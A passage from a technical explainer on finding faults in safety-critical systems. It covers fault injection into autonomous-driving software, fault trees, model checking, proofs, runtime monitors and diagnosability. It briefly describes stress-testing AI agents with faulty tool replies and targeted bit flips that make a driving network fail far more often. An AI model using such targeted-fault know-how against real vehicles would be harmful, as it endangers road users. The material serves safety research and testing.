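For three Apollo drives, this took less than four hours and produced 561 faults. Simulating them took another 54 hours, and 460 caused a hazard, usually a collision with a pedestrian. All 460 were in 68 of the 7,200 frames. In one of the drives, the critical moments came when the car first detected a pedestrian and when it began to brake.

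The simulations confirmed 82% of the network's selections but did not show how many dangerous faults it had missed. To find that out, the researchers would have had to simulate a good sample of the faults the network had classified as harmless.

Random injection is a form of sampling, so the $3/n$ rule applies to it, and finding no hazards supports a claim only about faults like those the tester drew. If the 5,000 random injections were independent draws, the rule would put the hazard rate below 0.06%. Yet the 460 confirmed hazards are already 0.16% of the 295,200 combinations in the three Apollo drives. The figures are compatible because they describe different sets of faults. For instance, 2,400 of the random injections were bit flips in the graphics processors running Nvidia's system.

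Jha and colleagues left out memory faults because they assumed that error-correcting memory would handle them. Such memory can repair one flipped bit in a word but not two. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, therefore flipped pairs of bits in the weights (the stored numbers that determine the output) of openpilot's neural network. There are over 53 billion such pairs. Testing each pair in a one-minute drive would take about 100,000 years.

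When Zhao and colleagues chose at random which bits to flip and when, the car followed too closely in 0.5% of runs and left its lane in 1%. Without any fault, the figures were 0% and 1%. They then chose the bits that most distorted the car's planned path and flipped them when the car was already close to another vehicle or to the edge of its lane. The car followed too closely in 42% of these runs and left its lane in 76%.

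A tester who had tried only random flips would have thought the network almost immune to them. Random runs are still the better guide to how often accidental flips cause trouble, since cosmic rays flip bits at random. The guided result matters more if an attacker can choose which bits to flip. Error-correcting memory can usually detect two flipped bits in a word, so a car that responded to the warning might avoid some of these hazards.

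### What "89% coverage" means

Sedaghatbaf and colleagues trained two neural networks to generate dangerous faults for a simulated cruise control. One network proposes faults, and the other learns to predict which of them will bring the car within four metres of the car in front. In the active mode, the method trains on the faults that differ most from earlier ones and whose outcomes the second network predicts with the least certainty, while in the passive mode it trains on randomly chosen faults.

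Each mode generated 12,800 faults. In the active mode 89% were critical, meaning they violated the distance requirement, compared with 81% in the passive mode. With uniform random choice the figure was about 10%. Sedaghatbaf and colleagues call this percentage "fault coverage", but it is the share of generated faults that were critical, not the share of all possible faults that the method explored. The 11,425 critical faults from the active mode could be many distinct problems or small variations on a few.

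Of the three results, only the random one estimates how much of the fault space is dangerous, and even that estimate depends on the limits the researchers set. They injected one fault type, an offset added to the acceleration signal, and varied its size, start time and duration from 0 to 7. They stopped at 7 because larger values usually caused a violation. In a trial of 100 faults with at least two values above 7, 87 were critical. With a higher limit, well over 10% of randomly chosen faults would probably have been critical.

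The experiment shows that a learned search can find many dangerous faults of a known type with far fewer runs. The method could not have found a frozen distance sensor or a delayed message, because neither was in its fault model.

### Bad values in live messages

The strongest evidence that injection finds faults in real software comes from a longer project, described in *Robustness Testing of Autonomy Software* (2018). Over five years, Hutchison, Zizyte and colleagues used a tool called ASTAA to test 17 autonomy systems, including humanoid robots, industrial arms and unmanned vehicles. ASTAA intercepts messages between a system's components and replaces some values with exceptional ones, such as infinity or "not a number". It leaves the other messages unchanged, because a robot needs continual sensor feedback to keep working. It then checks for crashes, freezes and violations of safety rules,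 such as moving while the emergency stop is on.

One robot regularly checked whether its speed exceeded a limit. When ASTAA replaced the speed with "not a number", the check always came out false, as any such comparison does in standard computer arithmetic. The robot therefore never detected that it was going too fast and kept accelerating.

Hutchison and colleagues analysed more than 150 bugs from 11 of the projects. One bad value in a single field was enough to trigger 42% of them. But many bugs also required the system to be in a particular state. Of the 133 bugs that the researchers could classify, 74 appeared only when suitable normal messages came before or after the bad value. One vehicle, for example, exceeded its speed limit only in reverse.

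About 5% of the bugs could be triggered without altering any messages. These were mostly configuration errors that ordinary tests could have found if they had run the same code. For the rest, the records do not allow a comparison with ordinary testing, so nobody can say how many bugs only injection would have found. The records also do not show how often the bad values would occur in service, but they do show that developers of many different systems had left serious bugs in the code that handles bad data.

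### Injecting effects instead of causes

A tester can inject the effects of faults without listing every possible cause. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026, first posted in October 2025), Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues altered the data that a simulated car's perception system sent to its controller. They removed vehicles from the data, added nonexistent ones, blanked out part of the view, shifted positions and delayed the information. A vehicle might disappear because of a dirty lens, a software bug or a broken chip, but the controller receives the same wrong data in each case.

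The car had to cross a street through a gap between five other vehicles. It collided in roughly 1 in 100 of the 8,695 baseline runs. In the 9,661 runs with fault injection, the odds of a collision were 3.09 times as high. Faults that made vehicles go missing raised the odds about fivefold. A delay of 0.29 seconds had no clear effect, but a delay of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds.

The overall figure depends on how often the researchers chose to inject hallucinations. At injection probabilities of 1% and 5%, the odds of a collision did not differ clearly from the baseline, but at 50% they were 8.5 times as high. This rise is good evidence that the hallucinations caused the extra collisions.

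The distance results are harder to accept. In the runs set up for "permanent" hallucinations, the average closest approach to another vehicle was 1.73 metres shorter than the baseline of 8.62 metres. But the simulator determined once per run whether to inject any, and on average it did so in only about 18% of these runs. Even if all of those had ended in contact, the average would have fallen by only about 1.57 metres. Something else must have differed between the two sets of runs, perhaps the extra computing time that the injection software needed. A golden run should rule out such differences.

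The study used one intersection and a deliberately simple controller, so its ranking of hallucinations may not apply to other cars. When the missing or invented vehicle was third in line, collisions were rarer than in the baseline. By design, the study also does not measure how often any cause would produce these effects.

Testers now use the same approach on AI agents, in which a language model calls other programs as tools. *AgentCheck* (2026) describes a testbed that alters the tools' replies. Five agents, built on older models such as GPT-4.1 mini, passed about 92% of tests in which a tool failed, but only about 48% of those in which a tool returned faulty data.

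### How complete can a fault model be?

Injection can only test faults that someone has put in the fault model. It helps to list faults by their effects rather than their causes, because a message between two components can fail in only a few basic ways: it can be missing, late, incorrect or sent when it should not be. A tester of the Patriot battery could have set its clock off by a third of a second and seen the radar look in the wrong place, without knowing why a clock might be wrong. But that test would not have revealed that the clock actually drifted. To find that, someone would still have had to ask how large the error could become, and then examine the code or leave the battery running.

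Even a complete list of basic fault types leaves an enormous number of particular faults to test. A wrong distance can take any value and change in any way over time, and one cause can corrupt several messages together. The 98,400 single faults in one Apollo drive make about 4.8 billion pairs. Jha and colleagues looked for single faults that were dangerous on their own, but a latent fault causes harm only in combination with a second one. A practical way to find such pairs is to disable each redundant part of the design in turn, then inject faults into whatever is supposed to take over. This works for the redundancy that engineers know about, but systems also have some by accident, as Avižienis and colleagues noted.

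Injected faults may also behave differently from real ones. In the Java study described earlier, methods masked some errors from artificial bugs but none from real ones. A single random bit flip does not reproduce the sequence-dependent failures of Google's defective processors, so software that survives thousands of flips may still fail on one of those processors.

Engineers usually choose the type, place and time of each fault by hand. Abboush (2025), in *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection*, had language models generate fault tests from a car's written safety requirements instead. The generated tests had an F1-score of 97.5%. This score combines the share of the models' answers that were right with the share of the right answers that the models found. Calculating the score requires a set of right answers, so it cannot show how many faults were missing from both that set and the models'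 output.

Some internet companies inject faults into their live services, a practice called chaos engineering. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) includes it among existing methods. The faults occur under the service's real hardware, configuration and uptime, including conditions nobody listed. If a backup server is already dead, switching off the main one will reveal that. A company can limit such a test to a small part of its service and stop it if customers suffer. Cutting the brakes of cars in traffic would be far too dangerous, so car makers have to do it on test tracks, with fewer cars and under fewer conditions.

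### Formal fault injection

Farooqui and Sangchoolie propose combining fault injection with formal methods, which use mathematics to reason about all of a system's behaviour. They call this formal fault injection and describe it as a vision more than a finished method. An engineer could use a formal specification to choose the faults most likely to cause a failure and inject only those. The results of injection could also improve the formal model. Falsification could find inputs at the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour, where a small fault is most likely to change the outcome.

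Their early trials used SUMO, a traffic simulator, with one car following another along 750 metres of a three-lane road. The cars had to reach the end without colliding or exceeding 36 metres per second. In one approach, the researchers described the cars in logical formulas so that a solver could search for fault settings that would break these rules. They could then check the solver's answers in the simulator.

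In the other approach, a program repeatedly queried the simulator to learn a model of the cars' behaviour, with and without faults. The resulting models were overly complicated, and the learning often never finished. Both approaches suffered from state-space explosion, in which the number of situations to consider grows too fast for a computer to handle.

Before the learning could start, the researchers also had to choose an "alphabet", the set of symbols for events in the model. They found it hard to find one that captured both normal and faulty behaviour. Even if the learning had finished, the model could have represented only the faults that this alphabet could express.

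## What can analysing a model find without running the system?

Engineers more commonly write a model themselves from the design than have a program learn one from a simulator, as Farooqui and Sangchoolie did. A model here describes the states a system can be in and the rules that lead from one state to the next. Engineers can then work out what follows from the rules, including in states that no test has produced.

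Simple arithmetic could have revealed the fault in the Patriot's clock. Each tick added an error of 0.000000095 seconds, so the error after $n$ ticks was $0.000000095n$. For 100 hours of operation, $n$ is 3.6 million and the error is about a third of a second, which is what misdirected the radar at Dhahran. An analyst could have calculated this without leaving a battery on for that long, but would first have had to notice that the conversion lost precision, and then to ask about long running times.

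### Fault trees

In failure mode and effects analysis, engineers list the ways each part can fail, then work out how each failure would affect the rest of the system and how anyone would notice it. For the car's backup brake channel, the entry for "dead" would be "no effect while the primary works, no warning". That identifies a latent fault before anyone has built the car. Engineers usually consider one failure at a time, so they can miss dangerous combinations.

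A fault tree starts from the accident and works down to its causes. Suppose the car's two brake channels share a power supply. The car cannot brake if the supply fails, or if the primary *and* the backup fail. Engineers call each smallest set of faults that is enough to cause the accident a minimal cut set. This tree has two, {supply} and {primary, backup}. If the faults are rare and independent, the probability of the accident is roughly

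$$P \approx \sum_{\text{cut sets}}\ \prod_{i\,\in\,\text{cut set}} p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of fault $i$.

On a ten-hour trip that begins with everything working, each channel fails with probability $10^{-4}$ at the failure rate used earlier. If the supply fails with probability $10^{-7}$, the total probability of failure is $10^{-7} + 10^{-4}\times10^{-4} = 1.1\times10^{-7}$. A third brake channel would hardly help, because the supply already accounts for 91% of the risk. But if nobody has checked the backup for 10,000 hours, the probability that it has already failed is about 0.1. The probability of losing both channels then rises to $10^{-5}$, a hundred times the risk from the supply.

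This calculation depends on failure rates from the records of similar parts, and on someone having noticed that the channels share a supply. It does not involve pedestrians.

### Letting the model break

An engineer drawing a fault tree for a large system by hand can easily overlook a way the accident could happen. A model checker explores every state of a model, so it can find these ways automatically if the model includes faults. To include them, engineers start with a model of the system working normally and add fault transitions, such as one that can change "backup working" to "backup failed" at any moment.

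For the car, the checker would report that the unsafe state is reachable and give the path: the backup fails, nothing visible changes, and then the primary fails. Engineers can also check whether the car can reach a state in which the backup has failed and no warning light is on. It can, in one step. Scenario tests that record only collisions cannot show whether that state is reachable.

In *Formal Design and Safety Analysis of AIR6110 Wheel Brake System*, Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues (2015) applied the method to an airliner's brakes. The team, from Boeing and the Italian research institute Fondazione Bruno Kessler, modelled a published teaching example from the engineering society SAE. The aircraft is hypothetical, but the design is realistic, with eight braked wheels, two hydraulic circuits, and an accumulator that stores pressure in case the second circuit's pump fails.

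SAE's document develops the brakes through four successive designs, and the team added a fifth. They first checked fault-free models against requirements such as "never lose all wheel braking". They then chose failure modes from a library, such as a valve sticking open or closed or a sensor sending a wrong signal, and a tool inserted them into the model. The final design had 261 possible faults. There are about 9.9 billion ways to choose up to five of them, but the checker can rule out large groups of states together instead of trying each combination.

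The team started 3,150 fault-tree calculations with various limits on the faults considered. All but 61 finished within ten hours. The table gives some results for SAE's final design.

| Unwanted event | Single faults that cause it | Minimal pairs | Minimal triples | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of all wheel braking | 0 | 6 | 627 | $4.5\times10^{-10}$ |
| All wheels brake without a command | 0 | 1 | 0 | $2.5\times10^{-11}$ |
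| One wheel brakes without a command | 9 | 12 | 2,596 | $1.2\times10^{-4}$ |

The first two probabilities are lower limits, because the calculations that allowed any number of faults ran out of time. The missing combinations would probably add little. If each fault has a probability of about one in 100,000, the 627 triples together add only about a thousandth as much as the six pairs. The figure for a single wheel is high for an event that must be "extremely improbable" during take-off under the requirement, but it also includes uncommanded braking at harmless moments, because the model leaves out the phase of flight.

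The analysis also found a design flaw earlier in the design process than SAE's document does. In the second design, the accumulator sits downstream of the valve that selects the hydraulic circuit, so an accumulator fault can make the wheels brake without a command. The document reports this problem only for the third design, after comparing cheaper control systems built on the flawed layout.

Bozzano and colleagues also tried a method that needs no list of failure modes. They gave each component a contract, a formal statement of what it must do under given conditions, and treated any breach of a contract as a possible fault. This produced fault trees for all the main requirements in a few minutes. The method covers causes nobody has thought of, as long as they act through a component in the model, but the trees can include combinations of faults that would not cause the accident.

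### Sets of states and proofs

Model checking works most naturally when there are finitely many states. A car's speed and position vary continuously, so reachability analysis calculates with whole sets of values. Suppose the car is travelling at 11 to 12 metres per second and its brakes slow it by 6 to 8 metres per second every second. Its braking distance is $v^2/2a$. The longest distance, at the highest speed and weakest braking, is $12^2/(2\times6) = 12$ metres. If a pedestrian is 15 metres ahead when the brakes engage, the car stops in time for every one of the infinitely many combinations in those ranges. If a dead channel halves the braking, the longest distance is 24 metres, and the analysis can no longer guarantee that the car will stop in time.

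Realistic systems rarely have such simple formulas, so the analysis usually computes a set somewhat larger than the true one. If the larger set contains no unsafe state, neither does the true one, but an unsafe state in the larger set may be a false alarm.

Theorem proving derives a requirement from the model by logical steps, which a computer program checks. Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, used it on a driving rule called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. The rule specifies how much distance a car must keep from the one in front:

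$$d = v_1\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{accel}}\rho^2 + \frac{(v_1+\rho a_{\text{accel}})^2}{2a_{\text{min}}} - \frac{v_2^2}{2a_{\text{max}}},$$

or zero if this is negative. Here $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ is the rear car's reaction time. The formula assumes the worst: the rear car accelerates at $a_{\text{accel}}$ throughout the reaction time and then brakes at only $a_{\text{min}}$, while the front car brakes at $a_{\text{max}}$.

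The proof uses a loop invariant, a statement that is true at the start and stays true after every step of driving. Here the invariant is that if both cars braked now, the rear one would stop behind the front one. It therefore holds however long the cars drive, which a simulation that resets after every short trip cannot show.

Strauss and Mitsch then connected the proof to executable code. The model allows any acceleration within the rule's limits, and they proved that particular controllers do only what it allows, so the safety proof also covers those controllers. A verified compiler translated them into Python for simulation. Tests can reveal bugs in a model not yet proved safe, and monitors derived from the model measure how well it agrees with observed behaviour.

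Such a proof doesn't show that its assumptions, like the braking figure, are true. With both cars at 20 metres per second, a reaction time of half a second, and values of 2, 4 and 8 for $a_{\text{accel}}$, $a_{\text{min}}$ and $a_{\text{max}}$, the safe distance is about 40 metres. If worn brakes reduce $a_{\text{min}}$ to 3, it is about 59 metres. A car that still keeps 40 metres can then hit the one in front. The proof contains no mistake, but it covers only cars that can brake at 4 metres per second squared.

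### Bounding a probability without sampling

Proofs can also deal with chance. Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas, in *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* (2007), bound the probability that a randomly disturbed system ever reaches an unsafe state. The method looks for a function $B$ of the system's state with four properties:

- $B$ is never negative.
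- $B$ is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
- $B$ is at most $\gamma$ in every starting state.
- On average, $B$ does not rise from one moment to the next.

If such a function exists, the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most $\gamma$. If we stop each run when it first becomes unsafe, the average of $B$ across runs starts no higher than $\gamma$ and never rises. $B$ is at least 1 for every run that has become unsafe and is never negative, so its average is at least the share of unsafe runs. That share therefore cannot exceed $\gamma$.

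As an example, suppose the gap between two cars grows by one metre each second with probability 0.6 and shrinks by one metre with probability 0.4. The unsafe state is a gap of zero. For a gap of $k$ metres, take $B(k) = (2/3)^k$, which is 1 at contact. One second later its average is

$$0.6\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^{k+1} + 0.4\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^{k-1} = \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^k,$$

so it does not rise. If the cars start at least ten metres apart, the chance that they ever touch is at most $(2/3)^{10}$, or about 1.7%. This covers any length of time, and nobody has simulated a single drive.

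The same subject is also called "stochastic safety verification", which makes it easy to confuse with input sampling. The method gets its probabilities from the equations and draws no inputs. *Ensuring Reliable Robot Task Performance through Probabilistic Rare-Event Verification and Synthesis* (Scher, Sadraddini and colleagues, 2023) describes a similarly named method that does sample, estimating a robot's failure probability by drawing disturbances.

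A certificate's bound is reliable only if the model's equations describe the real system accurately. If a worn part makes the gap equally likely to grow or shrink, $B$ rises by about 8% a second on average and the bound no longer applies. The cars are then certain to touch eventually. Engineers could include the wear in the model as another random event, but they would need to know how often it happens. Finding a suitable function is also hard. Prajna and colleagues use a numerical solver to search among polynomials, which takes much more computation as the number of state variables grows.

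### Models learned from runs

All these methods need a model, which may not exist for a controller that learned its behaviour from data. *Mosaic* (Xie, Song and colleagues, 2023) builds one from simulations. It records the system's states, compresses them to a few dimensions and divides the result into a grid. It then counts how often the system moves from one cell to another under each kind of action. If the system left a cell 200 times under some action and moved to a particular neighbour 50 of those times, the model gives that move a probability of 25%. A model checker can use these probabilities to predict danger while the system runs, or to guide a search for failures.

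Errors in the model do little harm to the search, because the simulator can confirm or rule out each suspected failure. Xie and colleagues report that their search outperformed three existing methods.

A clean result from the learned model is much weaker evidence than one from a model based on the design. If the system left a cell 3,000 times and never hit anything, the chance of a collision on the next move is zero in the learned model, although by the $3/n$ rule it could be as high as one in a thousand. If every simulated car had working brakes, the model contains no move to "backup dead". Checking every state of such a model therefore covers only what the simulations contained.

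### Proofs about real software

For most of the field's history, detailed proofs about code were too expensive for nearly everyone. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) gives the example of CompCert, a verified C compiler that took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of proof. AI has since made such proofs much cheaper. Inc. Russia reports that a university team's AI tool verified the protocol of the messaging app Signal in half a day for less than $500. A similar task had previously taken three specialists five months.

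Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest project so far. Anthropic and the company Theorem had Anthropic's model Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Claude started from the libraries' existing fuzz tests, which are small programs that pass generated data to one part of a library. It turned each test into a mathematical statement, for example that the program cannot crash with a memory error on *any* input up to a set size. There are more than $10^{240}$ possible inputs of 100 bytes, so no fuzzer could establish this by trying them all.

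According to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, the proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where other programs can call a library. They apply to the compiled machine instructions as well as the source code. Claude also found bugs that testing had missed for years, and in some cases repaired the code and proved the new version. One bug in an image decoder needed more than two gigabytes of memory and an input of about 64 megabytes, much larger than the files fuzzers normally use. Another bug depended on the order of a program's file operations.

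An input could trigger each of these bugs, and proof is very good at finding bugs of that kind. The guarantees are narrower for internal conditions. They apply to single-threaded programs for RISC-V processors, running on a mathematical model of the Linux operating system, so they don't cover races between threads. The proofs also assume that the processor executes each instruction correctly, which the defective chips in Google's and ByteDance's data centres did not.

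Claude's proofs for the project run to 180 million lines according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026), and a billion according to *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026). No human will read them all, and nobody needs to. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if an AI writes nonsense, because a small checking program rejects invalid proofs. Checkers can have bugs too, as *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* (Hindustan Times) acknowledges for Lean, a widely used one, but the article notes that programmers have written Lean's core in several languages, so that one version can catch another's mistakes.

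A greater worry is proving the wrong thing. An experiment described in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Help Net Security, 2026) shows how much depends on the stated requirement. Anthropic's researchers asked the model Claude Mythos 5 to find each of 21 known bugs in old code from four software projects. Its informal correctness proofs led to eight of the bugs when it had to work out for itself which rule the code should obey, and to all 21 when the researchers supplied the rule. Fuzzing with the model's help found none of the bugs without the rule and one with it.

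The AI model may have remembered some of the older bugs from its training data, so the absolute scores are hard to interpret. But the same AI model ran every method on the same bugs, and the gap between eight and 21 is large. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part is choosing the specification, the model and its assumptions. Both work for a company that sells verification, but the experiment supports their argument.

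### The gap between the model and the system

A proof is about a model, and someone has to show that the real system matches it. In the aircraft study, Bozzano and colleagues assumed that hydraulic fluid flows in only one direction, so they left out the valve that stops it flowing back. They also assumed that the accumulator never runs out of pressure and that most components respond instantly. Checking their model therefore could not reveal a leaking isolation valve, an empty accumulator or a command that arrives late, however long the checker ran.

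One design had two separate control units and another put both in a single box, but their fault trees were identical because the model assumed that the units fail independently. Bozzano and colleagues note that a shared box could, in very rare situations, break that assumption, and they left the question to later work. If a single event could disable all braking with a probability of only $10^{-8}$, the figure of $4.5\times10^{-10}$ would be more than 20 times too low.

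Adding detail makes a model more faithful but harder to check, because the number of possible states grows rapidly (state-space explosion). The 261 faults in the final aircraft design can combine in about $4\times10^{78}$ ways. Adding faults made the aircraft models two to three times larger. The team kept the calculations manageable partly by limiting how many faults could occur together and partly by leaving some faults out. Contracts help because they let engineers check each component separately, but someone has to write the contracts, and the final aircraft design needed 142 of them.

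Software has the same gap. Anthropic and collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare built FlashProve, which produces a cryptographic proof of which language model generated a given reply. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the system exists as a paper, a formal protocol in Lean and the code that runs. The team proved properties of the formal protocol but does not guarantee that the three versions match, so a person has to compare them.

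Testing can reveal some of these mismatches. Inc. Russia reports that the software-testing company Antithesis spent millions of dollars on formal verification, and that its own tests then found further flaws in the verified code. Antithesis sells a competing approach, but the result is plausible because a test on real equipment includes the parts that the model leaves out.

### Can proof make AI safe?

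Some researchers want to base the safety of advanced AI on proof. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro call this the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues propose combining a model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that shows the AI meets the specification according to the model.

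A proof covers every case in its model, including those too rare for sampling to find, and the proof checker works the same way whether or not the AI that wrote the proof is trustworthy. The objection that proofs are too expensive has weakened. Clark Barrett, a Stanford professor who co-founded a verification company, tells Metz in *Cyber Defence* that the methods behind recent AI proofs in mathematics can also verify software.

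Sceptics mostly accept that proofs about software are useful, but they doubt that anyone can model the physical world adequately or say precisely what counts as harm. To prove that a DNA sequence is harmless, for example, one would need to predict its effects in a human body. In 2022, a leading simulation of a single, unusually simple cell covered only 20 minutes of its life. Whether a chatbot's answer does harm may depend on who reads it and what they do next.

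Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, explain why the safety of older electronics was easier to analyse. Those systems had well-defined surroundings and deterministic behaviour, and the main concerns were broken parts and design mistakes, so engineers could model how each part might fail and how the effects would spread. An AI-based emergency brake must cope with streets that nobody can fully describe, using a neural network that may respond unpredictably to unfamiliar images. Rueß and Burton can still state the safety requirement, which is that if the car starts in any state in a known safe set, the brake must keep it within that set. Proving this assumes that someone can identify the set and that the sensors report the car's state correctly.

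Advocates reply that many useful claims are much narrower than "this AI does no harm". They suggest DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, or AI chips that provably stop working outside a permitted area. These proposals avoid having to simulate a human body. Proving the claims about software looks increasingly feasible after the 123 libraries, but establishing the claims about the machine is harder. A proof that a synthesiser's software rejects every sequence on a list does not show that a particular synthesiser runs that software, or that nobody has wired around the check. Someone has to keep inspecting the machine, because its owner can alter it after the proof is finished.

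## What can monitoring during operation catch?

A runtime monitor automates part of this inspection. It reads signals from the system in use, compares them with a requirement, and raises an alarm or triggers a safe response if the system violates that requirement. A monitor only has to check the run in progress, which is easier than drawing conclusions about future runs from tests, but it has to detect a violation early enough for a response to help.

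### From a requirement to a monitor

Engineers start with a safety goal and translate it into a condition on things the system can measure. In their 2025 review, *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues give the example of an industrial robot that must not collide with a human. The robot can stop whenever its laser detects an obstacle within its braking distance. A car following the same rule would stop for every object near the road. A car has to distinguish pedestrians from moving vehicles, which takes a neural network, so engineers need to monitor the network too.

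Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, describe how to do this for a network that detects pedestrians. They write each rule in signal temporal logic, a temporal logic for measured quantities. For example:

$$G\big((\text{distance}<30 \wedge \text{pedestrian}) \Rightarrow F_{[0,\,0.1]}(\text{confidence}>0.8)\big)$$

Here $G$ means "at every moment" and $F_{[0,\,0.1]}$ means "at some moment within the next 0.1 seconds", so whenever the network classifies something within 30 metres as a pedestrian, its confidence must exceed 0.8 within a tenth of a second.

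A program turns the rule into code that stores only as many recent readings as the rule's time limit requires. For each new camera frame, the code outputs whether the network has broken the rule and by what margin. In Yang and Wang's experiment, this took less than 0.1% of the processor time that the network used. A violation can trigger an emergency stop, a switch to a backup component, or a milder response such as slowing down and leaving more room.

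### Conditions that no tester chose

Tests on a healthy car cover only that condition, but a monitor in a customer's car works in whatever condition that car is in, including its particular chips, worn parts and hours since the last restart. Nobody has to list these conditions or reproduce them in a laboratory.

The Patriot's clock error grew by about 0.0034 seconds per hour. A monitor that compared the computer's time with an independent clock and raised an alarm at a difference of 0.01 seconds would have detected the error after about three hours, well before the battery lost the ability to track Scuds.

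A monitor that checked the tick count would have missed the error, though, because the error arose only in the conversion to seconds.

If monitors record each violation together with the system's condition, engineers can also estimate how often the fleet enters the conditions that the monitors detect. Fault injection cannot provide this estimate. Yang and Wang use such records to retrain the network and improve the rules.

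### A simple controller in reserve

The Simplex architecture is a standard way to connect a monitor to a safe response. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed it for trying out new controllers on safety-critical systems and for updating controllers while a system runs. It has three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe, a simple controller that engineers trust, and a monitor that selects which one controls the system.

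*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) explains why the backup should be a different kind of component from the one it backs up. Copies of one component share its design faults, so the same fault can disable them all, as happened with Ariane 5's two inertial units.

Suppose the high-performance controller is the car's driving software, and the trusted controller simply brakes as hard as it can. The monitor has to switch to the trusted controller while braking can still prevent a collision. The shortest safe distance comes from the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety formula given earlier, with the pedestrian in place of a stationary front car and the switching time in place of the reaction time. At 12 metres per second, with a switching time of 0.2 seconds, $a_{\text{accel}} = 2$ and $a_{\text{min}} = 6$, this distance is about 15.3 metres. The driving software is unrestricted at greater distances, and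 a mistake in it cannot cause a collision with someone standing in the road, provided that the monitor measures distance and speed correctly.

The guarantee also depends on the brakes. If a failed brake channel has halved the deceleration to 3 metres per second squared, the car needs about 28 metres to stop. The monitor will still switch at 15.3 metres, as designed, and the car will hit the pedestrian at nearly 9 metres per second. Simplex removes the need to trust the complicated software, but it requires more trust in the fallback, which the car may seldom use.

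Engineers could set the boundary at 28 metres for every car, but the trusted controller would then keep interrupting healthy ones. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (2026) addresses this trade-off using regions of attraction, which are sets of states from which a controller can bring the system back to where it should be. The method identifies these regions for several trusted controllers at design time, then combines them during operation to suit the current situation. This lets the high-performance controller stay in charge more of the time.

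The method kept a path-following robot safe when the researchers injected faults, and when the high-performance controller was a neural network trained to copy demonstrations. They tested it with equations, in a detailed simulator that included physical effects missing from their model, and on a physical robot. The physical trial matters most here because nobody had programmed the condition of the robot's hardware.

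Simplex builds on work done before deployment and doesn't replace it. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes it as a layer that gets alarm thresholds and known ways of failing from tests, and safety constraints from formal verification.

### When can anyone recognise a fault?

A monitor cannot detect a fault that does not affect the signals it reads. The theory of diagnosability makes this precise. It starts from a model of the system that includes the fault and a list of the events or readings an observer receives.

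A simple model of the car's backup brake has two states, "backup working" and "backup dead". At each step the car brakes and the observer records whether it slowed normally. The backup can die at any step and then stays dead. The primary channel works throughout, so the car slows normally in both states. A car whose backup died at step 3 therefore gives the same record as a car with no fault, "normal" at every step.

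Suppose the backup channel now has a pressure sensor, whose reading drops two steps after a fault and stays low. If a fault occurs at step 3, the reading is low from step 5 on. A working backup never gives a low reading, so at step 5 the observer can be certain that a fault has occurred.

Cassez (2010), in *A Note on Fault Diagnosis Algorithms*, states the general condition. Let $N$ be the set of records that fault-free runs can produce, and let $F_\Delta$ be the set of records from runs in which the fault happened at least $\Delta$ steps ago. An observer can always recognise the fault within $\Delta$ steps, without ever raising a false alarm, exactly when

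$$F_\Delta \cap N = \varnothing.$$

If the two sets share a record, any monitor must respond the same way to both runs that produce it, so it either misses a fault or raises a false alarm. If the sets share no record, a monitor that raises the alarm whenever the record so far is not in $N$ will catch every fault in time and raise no false alarms.

Engineers can check the condition before they build anything. They run two copies of the model side by side, let the fault happen in one, and search for a way to keep both producing the same readings. Without the pressure sensor, a copy with a dead backup and a copy with a working one can produce matching readings forever, but with the sensor, their readings differ after two steps. Cassez reports that the time this check takes grows only polynomially with the size of the model, although the monitor itself may need exponentially many states.

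Timing can serve as the extra observation. In one of Cassez's examples, an event $b$ follows an event $a$. If $b$ comes within three time units in every healthy run and later in every faulty one, a monitor can detect the fault by measuring the delay. In a variant, $b$ can come after 2.7 units with or without the fault, so no monitor can always detect the fault. An engineer could use a brake valve's response time in the same way, but only if a failing valve is slower than the slowest healthy one.

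### Immediate, bounded and eventual detection

The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) compare four small systems that differ in when an observer can be sure of a fault. The table adapts them to the backup brake, with the fault at step 3. N stands for a normal reading, L for a low one and a dash for a missing one.

| What the observer receives | Steps 1 to 8 | Detection |
|---|---|---|
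| Braking only | N N N N N N N N | Never |
| A signal that drops out at the moment of the fault | N N – N N N N N | Immediate |
| Pressure that falls after two steps | N N N N L L L L | Within two steps |
| Pressure that falls after an unpredictable delay | N N N N N N N L | Eventual, with no time limit |

Monitoring detects the dropout fastest, but this detection is also the most fragile because every later reading looks normal. A monitor that restarts at step 4 and loses its memory will never find the fault. Bollig's analysis assumes an observer who remembers the whole record.

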